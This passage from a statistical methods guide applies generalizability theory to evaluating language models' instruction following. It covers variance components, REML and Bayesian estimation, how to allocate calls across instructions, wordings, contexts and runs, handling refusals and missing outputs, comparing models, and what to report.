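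Each divisor is the number of scores that share the effect. Every context, for example, appears in 800 calls.

Restricted maximum likelihood, or REML, finds the components that make the data most probable after allowing for the estimated averages. On Kishore's simulated data, which had no gaps, the two methods agreed to three decimal places. REML is more convenient when responses are missing, because the subtractions then become complicated (Smith and Kline, 2025, *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses*). When Kishore deleted 3% of the ratings at random, no component changed by more than 0.001.

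The third option is a Bayesian logistic model, which uses the same terms on the log-odds scale and starts from a prior distribution for each component. It gives a range of plausible values for each component instead of a single estimate. Hardy and Kim computed their reliability coefficients from posterior draws, so the coefficients came with intervals too. With only three contexts, however, the prior will strongly influence the context component, so the evaluator should show the results under more than one prior.

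*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) argues for generalised linear mixed models, which include the logistic version. According to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work, the researchers applied the method to 22 language models and three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about reading tables and the other about logical fallacies. In the table-reading set, results on individual questions were more consistent, but differences between questions were larger. The method also gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but required more assumptions.

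A linear model fitted by REML is enough for planning. To compare a logistic model's variance components with the linear ones, the evaluator can simulate pass probabilities from the fitted logistic model and compute the variances on the probability scale.

### Negative estimates

Analysts commonly set a negative variance estimate to zero, and REML software usually does this automatically. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025) adds that a larger sample may resolve the problem.

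A variance estimate of zero is weak evidence that a source has no effect. In the invented example, the common effect of context has a true standard deviation of 4.5 points, yet about one in ten studies with three contexts would produce a variance estimate of zero or below. The evaluator should keep the term in the model and report the upper end of its interval.

Testing whether a variance component is zero requires a special significance test, because a variance can't be negative and the usual test assumes that estimates can err in both directions. In its chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the correct reference distribution, which for a single component amounts to halving the ordinary p-value. The lab also suggests checking whether a component changes the conclusion, such as the ranking, as well as whether it differs from zero.

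### Refusals and missing outputs

A refusal should count as a failure whenever the model should have complied. The refusal rate should also be reported separately, because a system prompt that makes a model refuse more often has a different effect from one that makes it write too much. The International Network suggests searching the logs for refusal phrases, or using a model to find refusals and checking its results against human labels.

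Timeouts and server errors are missing data. The software can repeat those calls, provided that the decision to retry doesn't depend on the response's content. The gaps may still not be random, because long responses are more likely both to time out and to break a word limit. Calculating the pass rate twice, counting every missing response first as a failure and then as a pass, shows how much this could matter. If 2% of responses are missing, the two pass rates will differ by 2 percentage points.

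Responses cut off by the evaluator's length limit are the most dangerous case. Messing wrote a fifth prompt for the MMLU analysis that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the limit cut off many responses before they reached an answer. Scoring these as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the prompt because it changed the answer format. In a study of instructions, the remedy is to raise the limit and rerun the whole design.

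### What limits the precision of the average

For the average over all 2,400 calls, the variance is each component divided by the number of independent draws behind it:

0.060/100 + 0.020/400 + 0.002/3 + 0.015/300 + 0.008/1,200 + 0.045/2,400 = 0.00139

The square root is 0.037, so the standard error of mean compliance is 3.7 percentage points. The context term, 0.002/3, accounts for nearly half of the variance, although the context component is the smallest of the six. The run component is more than twenty times as large but contributes about 1%.

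The next table compares other ways to spend the calls. Its last column gives the generalizability coefficient for telling instructions apart.

| Instructions × wordings × contexts × runs | Calls | Standard error of the average | Eρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 4 × 3 × 2 | 2,400 | 3.7 points | 0.83 |
| 100 × 4 × 3 × 20 | 24,000 | 3.7 points | 0.85 |
| 1,000 × 4 × 3 × 2 | 24,000 | 2.7 points | 0.83 |
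| 100 × 4 × 10 × 2 | 8,000 | 3.0 points | 0.89 |
| 100 × 2 × 12 × 1 | 2,400 | 3.0 points | 0.82 |
| 300 × 1 × 8 × 1 | 2,400 | 2.3 points | 0.68 |

Using ten times as many runs barely changes the standard error. Using ten times as many instructions lowers it, but no number of instructions can bring it below 2.6 points, the square root of 0.002/3, because they all share the same three contexts. If these contexts happen to raise compliance by 3 points compared with contexts in general, they raise it for every instruction, so adding instructions doesn't average out the error. Only adding contexts can lower this floor, which falls to 1.4 points with ten contexts.

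Giving each instruction three contexts of its own (a nested design) would remove the floor, because the luck of which contexts were chosen would average out over 300 of them. The standard error would be 2.7 points for the same 2,400 calls. But that design can't estimate the context component, so it wouldn't reveal how high the floor had been. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) explains that a crossed study, in which instructions share contexts, provides every component needed to predict the precision of a nested one, but not the reverse. An evaluator can therefore share contexts in the first study and give each instruction its own in routine testing afterwards.

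An evaluator who wants to know which instructions a model handles badly should avoid the last design in the table, despite its small standard error, because it tests each instruction in only one wording.

Real data also favour spreading calls across questions and wordings. Messing compared ways to spend a fixed number of calls on 200 MMLU questions. Running each prompt three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a plan based on the variance components, which used every question before adding wordings. Asking each question once in one wording did well until the questions ran out, after which extra calls brought no improvement. MMLU tests knowledge, and the comparison didn't vary context, so the results support giving reruns low priority but don't show how many contexts a study of instruction following needs.

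### Intervals, and how large a pilot should be

An estimate based on three contexts has two degrees of freedom. If context effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the context variance component, estimated at 0.002, runs from about 0.0004 to 0.088, or a standard deviation of 2 to 30 points. With ten contexts, the range is 3 to 8 points. The estimate of the wording component is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 0.015 to 0.025.

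This uncertainty carries over to the average. Multiplying the standard error of 3.7 points by the usual 1.96 gives a margin of 7 points, but the standard error depends heavily on those three contexts. Satterthwaite's approximation, which allows for this, gives a margin of about 9 points. With ten contexts, that margin is 6 points.

Resampling whole instructions, with all their wordings and runs, gives confidence intervals for most components without assuming normal distributions. It can't give one for the context component, because every resample contains the same three contexts.

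The right interval also depends on the claim. If the 1,200 prompts in the design were the only ones of interest, run noise would be the only error and the margin would be under 1 point. Keller and colleagues likewise distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider population.

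A pilot with 20 instructions, three wordings, four contexts and two runs takes 480 calls. It would produce about 22 disagreements between runs, enough to estimate the run component to within about 40%. It would also narrow the wording component to between roughly 0.008 and 0.032, but would show only that the context component is below about 0.044. The evaluator can use these results to help choose the number of wordings and runs, though the resampling method in *ReliableEval* is another way to choose the number of wordings. The context estimate is too imprecise to determine the number of contexts, so the main study should include as many as the evaluator can write and review.

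Żatuchin gives a rule for calculating the number of runs needed from a pilot. For a coefficient of 0.80, it is four times the run variance divided by the variance between cells. In the example this is 4 × 0.045/0.103, or 1.75, so two runs are enough. But the rule covers only the reliability of the exact prompts tested. Rerunning a single prompt still can't raise the coefficient across new wordings and contexts above 0.58.

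The same work shows why a pilot needs varied items. Five runs gave a coefficient of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question. An earlier version of the protocol recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that the supporting figures came from synthetic data, and now uses a pilot to set the number of runs.

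### Comparing two models

Both models should receive the same wordings in the same contexts, with calls to the two models interleaved. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's for each prompt and fits the one-model formula to the differences. The average from this fit estimates the gap between the models.

Shared contexts also set a floor on uncertainty here, but this floor comes from the interaction between model and context. Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, suggests that the floor can be high. The data covered 17 models under six agent harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of models with adjacent ranks. Intervals that included the interaction between model and harness did not separate any of these pairs.

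That interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. When two models are compared under a single harness, it alone gives the gap between their scores a standard error of 4.9 points, so a gap below about 10 points could be due to the choice of harness, no matter how many tasks the benchmark contains. Averaging over six harnesses lowers that threshold to about 4 points (both calculated here). Harnesses differ in more than their system prompts, so ordinary changes in context may well have a smaller effect on simple instructions.

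### A design for 300 calls

The International Network considers it an open question which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. For a study of consistency, varying the instructions, wordings and contexts matters more than repeating runs. The evaluator could take 60 instructions with two wordings each, write 12 contexts, and assign two contexts to every instruction so that each context is used with ten instructions. Running every combination once takes 240 calls, and rerunning a random quarter of them takes 60 more.

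The standard error of the average is 4.1 points, close to the 3.7 from 2,400 calls, because this design uses 12 contexts instead of three. REML can still separate all six components because the contexts overlap between instructions, but the estimates will be rough, since the 60 reruns would produce only about five disagreements. The compliance rate for any single instruction would also be imprecise, with a standard error of about 18 points.

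If even this is too much, the evaluator can fix the context and limit the claim to that context. Reruns are the last thing to drop.

### What to report

- how the evaluator chose the instructions, with every wording and context in full and the method for confirming that they are equivalent
- the model version, provider, dates and settings, including the system prompt and any reasoning setting
- the number of runs per cell, the order of the calls, the retry rule, and the counts of refusals, cut-off responses and missing outputs
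- the scorer, with its error rates for each wording and context
- the mixed-model formula, the scale, and which facets were fixed
- every variance component with its interval, including those estimated at zero
- average compliance with its standard error, and the wordings and contexts to which it is meant to apply
- the stored responses and any judge's verdicts, so that others can rescore them
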